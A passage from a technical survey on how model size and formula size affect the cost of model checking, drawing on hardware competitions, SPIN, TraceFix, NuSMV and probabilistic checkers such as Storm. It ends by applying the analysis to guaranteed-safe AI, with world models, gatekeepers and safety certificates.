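| Liveness, bit-level | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 83% |
| Safety, word-level without arrays | 330 | rIC3 | 267 | 81% |
| Safety, word-level with arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 | 53% |

The two tracks in which rIC3 came first use the same 330 circuits, so translating the circuits into single bits made little difference to its results. The low share of array benchmarks solved fits the idea that memory makes circuits hard to check, but those benchmarks are different designs, which could also explain the low share.

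These shares understate how well the tools handle everyday circuits. Before choosing the safety benchmarks, the organisers removed 5,412 of 20,532 candidates because every entrant had solved them within ten seconds. The liveness benchmarks came from the 2017 competition, and only two tools attempted them. The equal shares of 83% therefore do not show that liveness is as easy to check as safety.

The running times suggest that tools tend to solve a circuit quickly or not at all. On bit-level safety, rIC3 ran for a total of 207,908 seconds. If each of its 56 failures used the full hour, its 274 successes averaged only 23 seconds. Of the 594 bit-level benchmarks, 86 were not solved by any tool.

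Formula length plays almost no part in the Hardware Model Checking Competition. According to its *HWMCC'25* (2025) announcement, the organisers split benchmarks with several requirements into separate ones. In a liveness benchmark, a violation is a run on which a given condition is true infinitely often. Any more complicated temporal formula must be built into the circuit beforehand, so the computation it adds can't be distinguished from the computation the system requires.

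The Petri net contest uses varied formulas, but its totals do not show whether the unanswered ones are spread over many systems or concentrated in a few.

### Adding an endpoint or changing the property

A tool that stores states one by one stops at much smaller models. In *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN*, Aldea and Prelipcean (2026) checked a model of a security product from Bitdefender. A protected computer, called an endpoint, sends data about a suspicious file to a server. If the server does not answer in time, the endpoint tries an older server and then a weaker scan of its own. They asked whether a server failure can make the endpoint take the wrong action.

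Aldea and Prelipcean wrote six requirements and classified them by the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. Two of the requirements are that the endpoint never blocks a harmless file and that every scan eventually ends in a verdict. When written for a single scan, each of the six has exactly one temporal operator.

The table gives the number of states SPIN stored when it checked a safety requirement, the liveness requirement, and no temporal requirement at all.

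| Endpoints | Scans per endpoint | Safety | Liveness | No temporal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6,168 | 5,659 | 6,168 |
| 1 | 2 | 314,527 | 305,176 | 314,527 |
| 2 | 1 | 22,177,616 | 21,055,298 | 20,892,104 |
| 2 | 2 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

For the safety requirement, adding a second scan multiplies the number of states by 51, and adding a second endpoint multiplies it by about 3,600. Changing the requirement on a fixed system changes the number of states by at most 8%.

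The property has little effect on the size of the product. The automaton for a safety violation stays in one state until something bad happens. All the requirements hold, so it never leaves that state, and the product has one pair for each state of the system. The worst-case bound allows a factor of four for one temporal operator, but the factor here is 1 for the first two configurations and 1.06 for the third. For liveness, the automaton follows only runs on which the scan has not ended. The search can therefore skip whatever happens after the verdict, which is probably why it stored fewer states in the smallest configuration.

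Adding a second endpoint increases the number of states almost as much as adding an independent copy of the system would. Two independent copies of the smallest system would have 6,168², or about 38 million, combined states, and the search found 22 million with two endpoints. If a second scan multiplies each endpoint's share by 51, the configuration that failed would have about 51² · 22 million, or 58 billion, states. Storing them at eight bytes each would take more than 460 gigabytes.

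This is the clearest evidence here that the model dominates the cost, but it covers only very short formulas. The requirements compared were the same length, so the comparison cannot show how the cost changes as a requirement gets longer. Every requirement also held, so no search stopped early at a violation.

### Agent protocols and checking time

A larger set of systems seems to contradict this result. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write protocols, or sets of rules, for AI agents that work at the same time and share resources. The model checker TLC searches each protocol for errors such as deadlocks, and the language model repairs the protocol until TLC finds none. All 48 tasks ended with a verified protocol.

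The smallest verified protocol had 30 states and the largest had 7.7 million. Every final check took less than a minute, and the median time was under a second. Xia and colleagues conclude that "verification time does not track state-space size".

The number of states itself grew quickly as the tasks gained agents:

| Task | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Average growth per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
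| Full-stack development | 122 | 1,100 | 12,000 | 3.1 times |
| Dining philosophers | 336 | 17,000 | 867,000 | 7.1 times |
| Shared codebase | 525 | 33,000 | 2.1 million | 8.0 times |
| Report or survey writing | 434 | 72,000 | 7.7 million | 11.5 times |

The larger versions also have more locks or message channels, so the last column does not isolate the effect of adding an agent. The shared codebase and the philosophers use only locks, and their growth is very regular. Messages can make the growth faster or slower. With seven agents, full-stack development has 20 channels but only 12,000 states, perhaps because agents that wait for each other's messages can order their steps in fewer ways.

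The claim about time is plausible for small protocols. Of the 48 protocols, 37 have fewer than 100,000 states. On the largest protocol, TLC took 45 seconds for 7.7 million states, or about 170,000 states a second. At that rate, 100,000 states take 0.6 seconds and 1,000 take a few thousandths of a second. Starting TLC takes longer than that, so the total time barely changes with the number of states below about 100,000.

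It cannot stay flat for larger protocols, because TLC visits every reachable state. The three checks that took more than 30 seconds were all among the five with the most states:

| Task, with seven agents | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or survey writing | 7.7 million | 45 seconds | 171,000 |
| Code integration | 6.1 million | 47 seconds | 130,000 |
| Shared codebase | 2.1 million | 57 seconds | 37,000 |

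Xia and colleagues attribute these times to the combination of many agents and dense coordination, but their research-paper task is a counterexample. It has the same numbers of agents, locks and states as the shared codebase but finished in under 30 seconds, about half the time. Something other than size or coordination therefore caused the difference, which is large when the times span less than a minute. At 170,000 states a second, the malware detector's 22 million states would take over two minutes, and the lock with 30 processes would take more than a day.

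The one-minute maximum is also partly a result of selection. Five of the 29 repairs were needed because TLC had run out of time, all on hard tasks, and these repairs shortened the message queues or simplified the rules for retrying a failed step. In a separate test with a five-minute limit, one manufacturing protocol timed out at all three queue lengths that Xia and colleagues tried. The table of verified protocols lists it with 775,000 states, so the version that passed was probably reduced.

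Xia and colleagues found that some of these simplifications could remove behaviour that the original task needed, in which case the verified protocol covers less than the task. Model size thus affected the result, even though it barely appears in the final times.

TraceFix provides little information about formulas because every protocol had to meet the same few safety requirements. Xia and colleagues left out liveness requirements because an agent such as a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft forever.

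### Different requirements in a symbolic tool

In SPIN, changing the requirement barely changed the number of states. A bachelor's thesis from Delft, Mirea's *Performance Evaluation of Specification Types in NuSMV* (2026), suggests that the requirement can matter much more in a tool that uses binary decision diagrams. Mirea checked equivalent requirements in LTL, CTL and PSL on three standard models of adjustable size. One is an arbiter that decides which of several devices, called masters, may use a shared bus.

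The LTL liveness requirement is that a waiting master keeps requesting the bus until it gets it. Checking this requirement took 0.10 seconds with six masters, 6.09 with eight and 119.69 with ten. Going from eight to ten masters made the check about 20 times slower.

With ten masters, however, the time also depended heavily on the requirement. Checking a simple safety invariant took about 0.25 seconds, while checking a rule about priorities on the same arbiter took about 184 seconds, more than 700 times as long.

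This factor is hard to interpret for two reasons. Mirea let NuSMV remove the parts of the system that cannot affect the requirement, so the tool may have checked the simple invariant on a smaller model. The priority rule also names every master, so the formula grows with the system.

The number of temporal operators does not explain the times either. The invariant has one and the two slow requirements have two each, but a requirement with three took only 3.63 seconds on a different system, a model of 18 processing pipelines.

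Mirea's comparison of LTL and CTL also had mixed results. With ten masters, the liveness check took five times as long in LTL as in CTL, but on the 18 pipelines LTL was almost four times faster. The models were small enough for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so these results are weak evidence about industrial designs.

### A controlled experiment

None of these studies keeps the system fixed and lengthens the formula step by step. A suitable experiment would vary both in a grid, and the lock shows what it might find. Take the requirement

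(F c3 ∧ F c4 ∧ … ∧ F c12) → G¬(c1 ∧ c2),

which states mutual exclusion for processes 1 and 2 under ten assumptions, each that some other process becomes critical at least once. An engineer would leave the assumptions out, since mutual exclusion holds without them. Here they are useful because the tool has to search the whole product.

Suppose the automaton uses one bit to record whether each assumption has come true. All combinations of these bits can occur in every state of the lock, so each assumption exactly doubles the number of reachable pairs:

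| Processes | No assumptions | 5 assumptions | 10 assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28,672 | 917,504 | 29 million |
| 16 | 589,824 | 19 million | 604 million |
| 20 | 12 million | 369 million | 12 billion |

An extra process slightly more than doubles the number of pairs, so in a state-by-state search, an extra assumption adds almost as much work as an extra process. In this example, the model accounts for more of the work than the formula in practice only if engineers add components more often than assumptions of this kind.

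A symbolic tool could behave quite differently. Every combination of the assumption bits is possible in every state, so the decision diagram for the reachable pairs does not need to test those bits. With 20 processes, the diagram has about 60 nodes with or without the ten assumptions, although the diagrams for intermediate steps are larger. The experiment would therefore have to include both kinds of tool.

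A test would also have to separate the effect of a formula's length from the effect of its automaton's size. The requirement with ten assumptions has 35 symbols and "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" has 34, but the first has a violation automaton with about two thousand states and the second has one with 12. If both formulas slowed the search equally, length itself would be the problem, for example because translation is slow. If only the formula with assumptions slowed it, the problem would be the size of the automaton.

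For each cell of the grid, the experimenter would record memory use and the times and state counts proposed for the survey in the last section, keeping the same settings throughout. One set of runs should have automatic removal of irrelevant parts turned off and another should have it turned on, to avoid the difficulty in Mirea's comparison. The grid should include some requirements that hold and some that fail. Small systems need repeated runs because start-up time can hide the effect of size, as it did in TraceFix.

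The Model Checking Contest already provides the data for an easier, approximate test. Its organisers publish the models and 32 LTL formulas for each of the 1,953 instances. A researcher could translate every formula with Spot and compare the automata for answered and unanswered formulas on the same instance. If a tool usually answers either all 32 formulas or none, the model determines where it stops. If it often answers only some, and the unanswered ones have larger automata, the formula matters too.

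## Whether the asymmetry holds for probabilistic models

The transition systems so far show which steps are possible but not how likely they are. A Markov chain adds a probability to every step, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state sum to 1. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a scheduler chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next step. For a Markov chain, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that a run satisfies φ. For an MDP, it computes the lowest or highest probability that a scheduler can achieve.

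Probabilities can replace fairness assumptions. Suppose the two-process lock tosses a fair coin to choose the next state whenever two are possible. One round of the loop that starves process 1 then has probability 1/4, so the run that repeats it forever has probability 0. The requirement G(t1 → F c1) holds with probability 1, although the starving run still exists. If a scheduler makes all the choices instead, it can follow the starving run and reduce the probability that the requirement holds to 0.

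### The bounds for chains and decision processes

In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis settled how the cost depends on model size and formula size. They started from Lichtenstein and Pnueli's premise that programs tend to be large and specifications short.

| Model | Question | Time | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition system | Does every run satisfy φ? | \|M\| · 2^O(\|φ\|) | PSPACE-complete |
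| Markov chain | Does φ hold with probability 1? | \|M\| · 2^O(\|φ\|) | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain | What is the exact probability of φ? | polynomial in \|M\|, exponential in \|φ\| | |
| Decision process | Does φ hold with probability 1 under every scheduler? | \|M\|² · 2^(2^O(\|φ\|)) | complete for doubly exponential time |

For Markov chains, the asymmetry is the same as before. For decision processes, it is much sharper, because the time is still polynomial in the model but doubly exponential in the formula. Unlike a lower bound based on PSPACE-hardness, the doubly exponential lower bound holds whether or not P equals PSPACE, because problems that provably require doubly exponential time reduce to this one.

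The algorithm for Markov chains removes the formula's temporal operators one at a time, starting with the innermost. Take ¬c2 U c1, which means that process 1 gets the lock before process 2 does:

1. The algorithm finds the states where the answer is certain. The formula is true in ci and ct and false in ic and tc.
2. It solves linear equations for the other states. The probability is 1/2 in ii, 3/4 in ti, 1/4 in it and 1/2 in tt.
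3. It splits each of these four states into two copies, one for runs that will satisfy the formula and one for runs that will not, and adjusts the probabilities. From the first copy of ti, the next state is ci with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.
4. It replaces ¬c2 U c1 by a new proposition that is true in the copies where the formula will hold.

The lock now has 12 states instead of 8. Each operator at most doubles the numbers of states and transitions, so k operators multiply the size of the chain by at most 2ᵏ. To decide only whether the probability is 1, the algorithm can skip the equations, because the answer depends on which steps are possible and not on their exact probabilities.

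This method does not apply directly to decision processes. The probability that process 1 gets the lock first depends on choices the scheduler has not yet made, so a state has no single value for the algorithm to use. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore used automata instead.

### Why guessing fails

A Büchi automaton for an LTL formula can guess what will happen later in the run. In ordinary model checking this is harmless, because the search only needs to find one series of guesses that works. When the model checker computes a probability, guessing can give the wrong answer.

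The formula FG p, "from some point on, p always holds", shows the problem. Consider a Markov chain with four states:

| State | p | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a (initial) | true | b or c, with probability 1/2 each |
| b | false | a or d, with probability 1/2 each |
| c | true | c |
| d | false | d |

A run satisfies FG p exactly when it reaches c. If x is the probability of reaching c from a, then x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3.

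The usual automaton for FG p has a waiting state W and an accepting state N. It can move from W to N whenever p is true, which amounts to guessing that p will hold forever, and it gets stuck if p becomes false afterwards. When the model is in state a, the automaton can either stay in W or move to N. The product therefore has two copies of each step from (a, W), and the probabilities of all the steps from (a, W) add up to 2, so the product is not a Markov chain.

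Neither of the two obvious fixes gives the correct probability. If the automaton always moves to N at the first opportunity, it accepts only when the first step leads to c, which gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. Adding up the probabilities of all accepting paths counts runs that stay in c repeatedly, because the automaton can move to N at any step of such a run.

A deterministic automaton avoids both problems. Vardi's argument showed that no deterministic Büchi automaton can express FG p, but a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is more flexible, can do so with two states. It moves to state Y after reading a letter with p and to state Z after reading one without. It accepts if the run visits Y infinitely often and Z only finitely often. Because each letter determines the next state, the automaton's product with the chain is again a Markov chain, with the same probabilities.

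A run of a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component, which is a strongly connected component with no way out, and visits all of that component's states infinitely often. The tool therefore only has to classify the bottom components and compute the probability of reaching an accepting one. In the example, the component for c is accepting and the component for d is not, so the probability is 2/3.

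### Automata that guess only at the start

Full determinism is not always necessary. A Büchi automaton is limit-deterministic if it has no more choices once it reaches an accepting state. The automaton with states W and N is limit-deterministic because its only choice is when to leave W. If the tool treats that choice as part of a scheduler's decision and looks for the best strategy, it finds that the automaton should wait in W until the run reaches c, which gives the correct probability of 2/3.

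*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, 2016) extends this idea to all of LTL. The first part of the automaton guesses which subformulas beginning with G will eventually hold, and a deterministic second part checks the guess.

Some limit-deterministic automata still give wrong probabilities. The formula F p ∨ G¬p is true of every run, since p either happens at some point or never does. An automaton could guess in its first step which disjunct is true and then check it deterministically. If a later coin toss decides whether p happens, the guess is right only half the time, so the computed probability is 1/2 instead of 1.

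Such an automaton can still show that a probability is above 0, because some guess succeeds with positive probability. That is enough for Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who verify φ by building an automaton for ¬φ and checking whether any scheduler gives ¬φ a positive probability.

Exact probabilities require a stricter class of automata. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if its choices never prevent a scheduler from achieving the maximum probability. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) characterises this class and shows that simulation-based methods for shrinking automata preserve the property.

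### The second exponential

Removing guesses can make an automaton exponentially larger, and the automaton for the formula may already be exponentially large. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's construction starts from a Büchi automaton with n states. At some visit to an accepting state, the new automaton begins to track two sets:

- Q contains every state that the original automaton could have reached since that visit.
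- P contains the states in Q that it could have reached by passing through an accepting state since the last reset.

When P and Q become equal, the new automaton accepts at that step and resets P. Each of the n original states can be in both sets, only in Q, or in neither, so there are up to 3ⁿ combinations. That is 59,049 for 10 states and about 3.5 billion for 20.

Some formulas force a deterministic automaton to be this large. Suppose a run lists five-bit numbers, each after a marker #, and then a single marker $ followed by one last number. The formula

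F(# ∧ (Xp ↔ F($ ∧ Xp)) ∧ … ∧ (X⁵p ↔ F($ ∧ X⁵p)))

requires the last number to match an earlier one. On such runs, an automaton that guesses which number will recur has to remember only that number, so about 130 states are enough. A deterministic automaton must remember the whole set of numbers that have appeared. There are 2³² such sets, so it needs at least 4.3 billion states for a formula of 67 symbols. With six-bit numbers, the formula has 86 symbols and the automaton needs at least 2⁶⁴ states.

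The lower bound for decision processes shows that a better translation cannot avoid the double exponential in general. Its proof encodes a Turing machine with 2ⁿ tape cells, using a model and a formula whose sizes are proportional to n. After each step of the machine, the scheduler writes out the tape cell by cell. Then n coin tosses pick one cell, and the formula requires only that this cell changed correctly. Because the coins are tossed after the tape is written, a wrong symbol in any cell violates the formula with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. The simulation repeats forever, so a scheduler that keeps writing wrong symbols violates the formula with probability 1.

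A machine with 2ⁿ cells that has to win against an opponent can solve problems that need doubly exponential time. In this proof, coin tosses replace the opponent and choose some of the machine's moves. The model grows with n, but the upper bound is only quadratic in |M|, so the double exponential must come from the formula.

This changes the earlier comparison between the formula and the system description D. For transition systems, the two lengths affect the bound in the same way, as 2^O(|D| + |φ|). For decision processes, the bound is

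2^(O(|D|) + 2^O(|φ|)).

If all the hidden constants were 1, a formula of 10 symbols would contribute slightly more to this bound than a system with 1,000 bits of state. In the worst case, a formula can therefore contribute more than the model even when it is far shorter than the model's description.

### Simpler formulas

Kini and Viswanathan (2017), in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, show that the difficulty depends on both the temporal operators in the formula and the probability threshold being checked. For formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, deciding whether some scheduler gives a probability above 0 is NP-complete. Deciding whether some scheduler reaches a given positive threshold is complete for doubly exponential time. This second problem is just as hard when the threshold is 1, so the difficulty does not come from arithmetic with complicated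 probabilities.

Adding X makes the first problem complete for singly exponential time but doesn't change the complexity of the second. Both of the lock's requirements use only F and G. Checking that they hold with probability 1 under every scheduler is therefore the easier case, because the tool only has to determine whether their negations can have positive probability.

Common formulas also have small deterministic automata. The table gives sizes without counting a state for runs that have already failed:

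| Formula | States with guessing | States without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → F s) | 2 | 2 |
| FG p | 2 | 2 |
| F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀ | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G p₁₀ | 11 | 1,023 |
| The last five-bit number matches an earlier one | about 130 | at least 4.3 billion |

In the 1999 survey by Dwyer and colleagues, the five most common patterns that apply to a whole run each need a deterministic automaton with at most two states. Determinization therefore causes no second exponential blowup for most of the survey's requirements.

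For less common formulas, the type of automaton matters more. Sickert and colleagues report that limit-deterministic automata can be significantly smaller than deterministic Rabin automata. Kini and Viswanathan also obtained smaller automata than earlier tools in experiments on their own translation to limit-deterministic automata. Automaton size is a more serious problem in synthesis, which needs full determinism. *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) reports that the deterministic automata used in synthesis often grow very fast in practice.

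### What limits Storm and PRISM

In *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026) measured how the running time of Storm, an established probabilistic model checker, depends on the model and the formula. Their benchmarks are Markov chains that describe a file-transfer protocol (BRP), an anonymity protocol (CROWDS), contract signing (EGL), leader election (Leader) and circuits built from unreliable parts (NAND). They wrote most of the formulas themselves to make them more complex than those in the standard benchmark set.

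The table gives the range of total times over all formulas for each model. In the third column, Storm receives the original model and formula. In the fourth, a separate program first builds the product of the model and a deterministic Rabin automaton, then passes that product to Storm. The last column adds path shortcutting, the new method.

| Model (formulas) | States | Storm alone, seconds | Product built first, seconds | With shortcutting, seconds |
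|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (3) | 4,244 | 0.27–0.28 | 0.04–0.44 | 0.27–0.45 |
| BRP (11) | 5,192 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.04–0.35 | 0.04–0.26 |
| EGL (8) | 115,710 | 6.7–6.8 | 0.3–3.3 | 0.4–3.3 |
| CROWDS (5) | 359,622 | 15.8–16.1 | 1.5–20.6 | 1.6–20.8 |
| NAND (3) | 18,826,082 | 1,055–1,063 | 988–1,065 | 473–494 |

When Storm runs alone, the size of the model explains almost all the variation in time. The largest model has over 4,000 times as many states as the smallest, yet the time per state is always between 44 and 92 microseconds. Changing the formula changes the time by less than 5% on every model except BRP.

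These figures probably understate the effect of the formula, because much of the time seems to go into handling the model's labels, which mark where each proposition is true. The separately built product keeps only the few labels that the acceptance condition needs. Without that overhead, the slowest formula on CROWDS takes 14 times as long as the fastest.

Formula length does not explain that difference, because the slowest and fastest CROWDS formulas are negations of each other. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the acceptance conditions. For the fast formula, Storm has to check only that certain states recur forever, while for the slow one it must also check that other states eventually stop occurring. Since the two formulas' probabilities add up to 1, a tool could save most of the time by checking the easier formula and subtracting the result from 1.

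A longer formula also did little to slow checking on BRP. One requirement is the conjunction of five others and has ten temporal operators. A deterministic automaton for it needs at most 244 states, because the five parts have three active states each, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations, and all failures can share one more state. With the product built first, the check took 0.057 seconds, while the five parts took between 0.035 and 0.35 seconds each.

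### Shortcuts through the model

Path shortcutting uses the formula to reduce the model. Suppose the requirement is G(a → F b), and one step with label a always leads to a step with label b. From any state of the deterministic automaton, reading a and then b has the same effect as reading b alone. The program can therefore replace the two steps with one and multiply their probabilities. If it can replace every step into a state this way, it can delete the state. In one example, this reduces a chain from six states to four, although no two of the original states are equivalent in the usual sense.

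On NAND, shortcutting removed 10.9 million of the 18.8 million states. The total time for checking the requirement that the circuit is eventually reliable fell from 1,065 to 494 seconds, roughly in proportion to the number of states. Merging equivalent states, the standard reduction, saved less than 1% on the same task.

The paper's largest speed-up, a factor of 18 on EGL, came from building the product separately with fewer labels rather than from shortcutting. The time fell from 6.74 to 0.37 seconds with shortcutting, and to 0.34 seconds without it.

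Removing states can even make a check slower. On Leader, shortcutting deleted only 17 states but increased the number of transitions in the product from 5,268 to 132,103, because each deleted state had many transitions in and out. The total time rose from 0.04 to 0.44 seconds.

### Which size matters first

For Markov chains, the evidence suggests that model size affects the cost of checking more than formula size does. In theory, the cost is only singly exponential in the size of the formula, and in tests by Matsumoto and colleagues, even deliberately complicated formulas affected the cost less than the number of states did. An ordinary model checker can also stop at the first violation it finds, whereas the exact probability may depend on every reachable state. Matsumoto and colleagues also report that performance drops sharply once the model no longer fits in memory.

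There is less evidence for Markov decision processes, because these benchmarks don't include them. In *MoChiBA* (2016), Sickert and Křetínský identify the size of the product as the limiting factor, which is why they extended PRISM to use smaller limit-deterministic automata. The product's size depends on both the model and the formula, so their finding doesn't show which matters more.

With a two-state automaton, the product has at most twice as many states as the model, so for common requirements the model is still likely to be the first obstacle. The formula can be the first obstacle when a requirement depends on many past events at once. For example, translating the five-bit matching formula to a deterministic automaton would exhaust a computer's memory even if the model had only a few dozen states.

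## What the asymmetry means for guaranteed-safe AI

Decision processes also appear in a proposal for making advanced AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing gives too little assurance about the most capable systems, because testers can miss serious failures. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

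Guaranteed-safe AI looks like model checking with an enormous system and a tiny formula. A running time linear in |M| and exponential only in |φ| sounds most attractive in this case, but how much the bound helps depends on how large a world model has to be and whether the specification is as short as it looks.

### From the definition to a decision process

Dalrymple and colleagues define each part as a function. A policy takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that value. The AI system passes if the result lies in an agreed range.

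Suppose an AI system runs a drainage pump that fails in each hour with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, and any failure causes a flood. The specification's value is the lowest probability the model allows of getting through 24 hours without a flood. In the worst case the failure probability is 0.001 every hour, which gives 0.999²⁴, or about 0.976. If the agreed range is 0.97 and above, the system passes.

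Once the policy is fixed, the open choice of distribution acts as the scheduler in a Markov decision process. Model checking such a process can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but G¬harm avoids this because a two-state deterministic automaton can record whether harm has happened. The verifier then only has to compute the highest probability of reaching a harmful state, which takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

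The policy's memory is part of the system too. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, far more than the number of states in any world model discussed here. Nora Ammann's defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore says that the guarantees concern the world model and not large AI models.

One way to leave the large model out is to check its output, such as a plan or a small controller, before anyone uses it. Another is to put a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world, and to model the AI system as able to take any action the gatekeeper permits. The AI system then adds no states, and the proof holds for any AI system behind the gatekeeper.

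Dalrymple and colleagues do not estimate how many states a world model would have. They say it need not be a complete model of the world, and that a more abstract model may make verification easier but predictions less accurate. They describe formal verification as "often hard to produce, even for relatively simple computer programs", and list verification at scale among the proposal's "difficult problems". For their most ambitious option, a world model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, they expect "immense computational complexity", which they hope to reduce by combining approximate models of different parts.

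### Why the cost might be manageable

The argument for optimism has three parts. First, G¬harm has three symbols and one temporal operator, so its automaton barely enlarges the search. Second, the engineer chooses the world model, unlike someone checking a finished chip, and can leave out whatever the specification doesn't depend on. Third, a verifier with an inductive invariant doesn't have to search the states.

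Consider a factory with 100 robot cells. Three Boolean variables describe each cell: whether a person is inside, whether the robot arm is moving and whether the door is locked. An AI system schedules the work, but a gatekeeper enforces these rules:

- People can enter or leave only while the door is unlocked.
- The arm can start only if the door is locked and the cell is empty.
- The door can unlock only while the arm is stopped.

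The model has 300 Boolean variables, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, of which about 8 × 10⁶⁹ are reachable. "Harm" means that a person is in a cell with a moving arm. To prove that harm cannot occur, it is enough to prove that in every cell, if the arm is moving, the door is locked and the cell is empty. Each of the 100 cells has six kinds of step (enter, leave, lock, unlock, start and stop), so a program can check the whole proof with 600 small tests, however many states the model has.

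A similar method bounds the probability of harm. A supermartingale certificate assigns every state a non-negative number that is at least 1 in every harmful state and never increases on average from one step to the next. The number at the initial state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a harmful state. The checker again checks only single steps.

Finding a certificate is harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack, and note that a program for checking proofs can be a few hundred lines long. AI systems could do the search, as AFRA did for hardware designs, without anyone having to trust them. Developers can also spread out the effort by reusing a world model and a specification for many AI systems.

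However, a proof can be long even if the program that checks it is short. Under the usual complexity assumptions, some true safety requirements have no short invariant, so checking is fast only when the system's structure allows a short proof.

### Why linear time may be no comfort

A search that visits a billion states a second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to cover the 2 × 10⁹⁰ states that 300 Boolean variables can represent. Those variables hold only about 38 bytes of information, less than ten 32-bit numbers. The largest agent protocol that TraceFix verified had 7.7 million states, equivalent to about 23 Boolean variables. Because the running time is linear in |M|, a computer twice as fast can handle one more variable in the same time.

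The factory avoids this because its cells do not affect one another. If the 300 variables were instead the memory of a program that decides when to unlock the doors, the answer could depend on a very long computation, and nobody knows a method that always finds a shortcut. Most world models would presumably fall between these two cases. A power grid, for example, has many similar parts, but a fault in one can overload its neighbours.

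For a fixed formula, checking time grows linearly with the number of states, but many physical models have infinitely many states. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann wants a modelling language that does not assume state spaces are finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. To get a finite number of states, an engineer would have to divide each continuous quantity into intervals. A drone needs at least 12 numbers to describe its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. Dividing each number's range into 100 intervals gives 10²⁴ states for one drone and 10⁴⁸ for two.

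A certificate for a continuous system replaces the list of boxes with an inequality that must hold throughout a region. Many tools prove such inequalities by splitting the region into smaller and smaller boxes, so the number of dimensions can still limit them. Ammann doubts that older techniques, developed for hand-written programs, can handle the size and complexity of a physical system controlled by a neural network. The thesis presents learned certificates as a promising but not yet established alternative.

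### The cost inside the word "harm"

LTL treats atomic propositions as given. The standard algorithm reads from the table of states whether "harm" is true in each one, and the size of the formula does not include the work of deciding that. In practice the definition of harm has to go somewhere:

| How the engineer defines harm | Where the cost goes |
|---|---|
| One variable of the model | No extra cost |
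| A list of permitted actions | A lookup for each action, after people have written the list |
| A circuit over the model's variables | An evaluation at each state, or part of a solver's problem |
| A learned classifier | The same, and possibly a model of the classifier's inputs |
| A limit on a duration or a total | Extra state variables |
| A comparison with what would otherwise have happened | A second copy of the model |

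When the definition is a circuit, the amount of work depends on the kind of tool. A state-by-state search evaluates the circuit once in each state, so a circuit of 10,000 gates and a system of 22 million states require 220 billion gate evaluations. At a billion evaluations per second, that takes less than four minutes. The work grows in proportion to the definition's length, but the exponential factor doesn't change because the definition contains no temporal operators.

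In a symbolic tool, the circuit becomes part of the problem the solver must solve. Checking G¬harm can then be as hard as showing that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable, as in de Haan and Szeider's example of a system that chooses all its values in one step. G¬harm still has three symbols and the system takes only one real step, so all the difficulty comes from the definition of harm.

A learned classifier can be at least as hard to check as a circuit. In a common kind of neural network, each unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For inputs that are 0 or 1, such a unit can compute "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1) and "not x" as 1 − x. A network can therefore copy any circuit with about one unit per gate.

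Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on. A solver that had to try every on/off pattern would face up to 8,192 of them for 13 units and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. Good solvers rule out most patterns without trying them, but larger networks are still harder to check. The ranking networks of Giacobbe and colleagues had 13 hidden units, and even at that size the solver's check took longer than training on 97% of tasks.

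A neural classifier's inputs can add more work to verification than the network itself. If the classifier recognises danger from camera images, the world model has to describe which images each state could produce. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, at eight bits per pixel, has 80,000 bits, compared with 300 for the whole factory. A classifier that reads the model's own variables avoids this, but it has to be trained on them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow logical specifications to use neural components for concepts that are hard to define by hand, but do not discuss how much work this adds to verification.

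A simple definition of harm may also miss some harms. The factory's rules allow a door to lock while a person is inside. This doesn't count as harm because the arm can't start, but the person could be trapped for days. Forbidding anyone from being trapped for more than an hour requires adding a timer to the model for each cell. A timer that counts to 60 minutes takes six bits, so 100 of them raise the number of variables from 300 to 900, while the specification remains G¬harm.

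Much of this growth is avoidable, because "harm" now stands for 200 different events, two in each cell, and a tool can check them separately. Each check then needs at most one timer, or 306 variables. Writing the specification as 200 formulas makes it much longer but easier to check.

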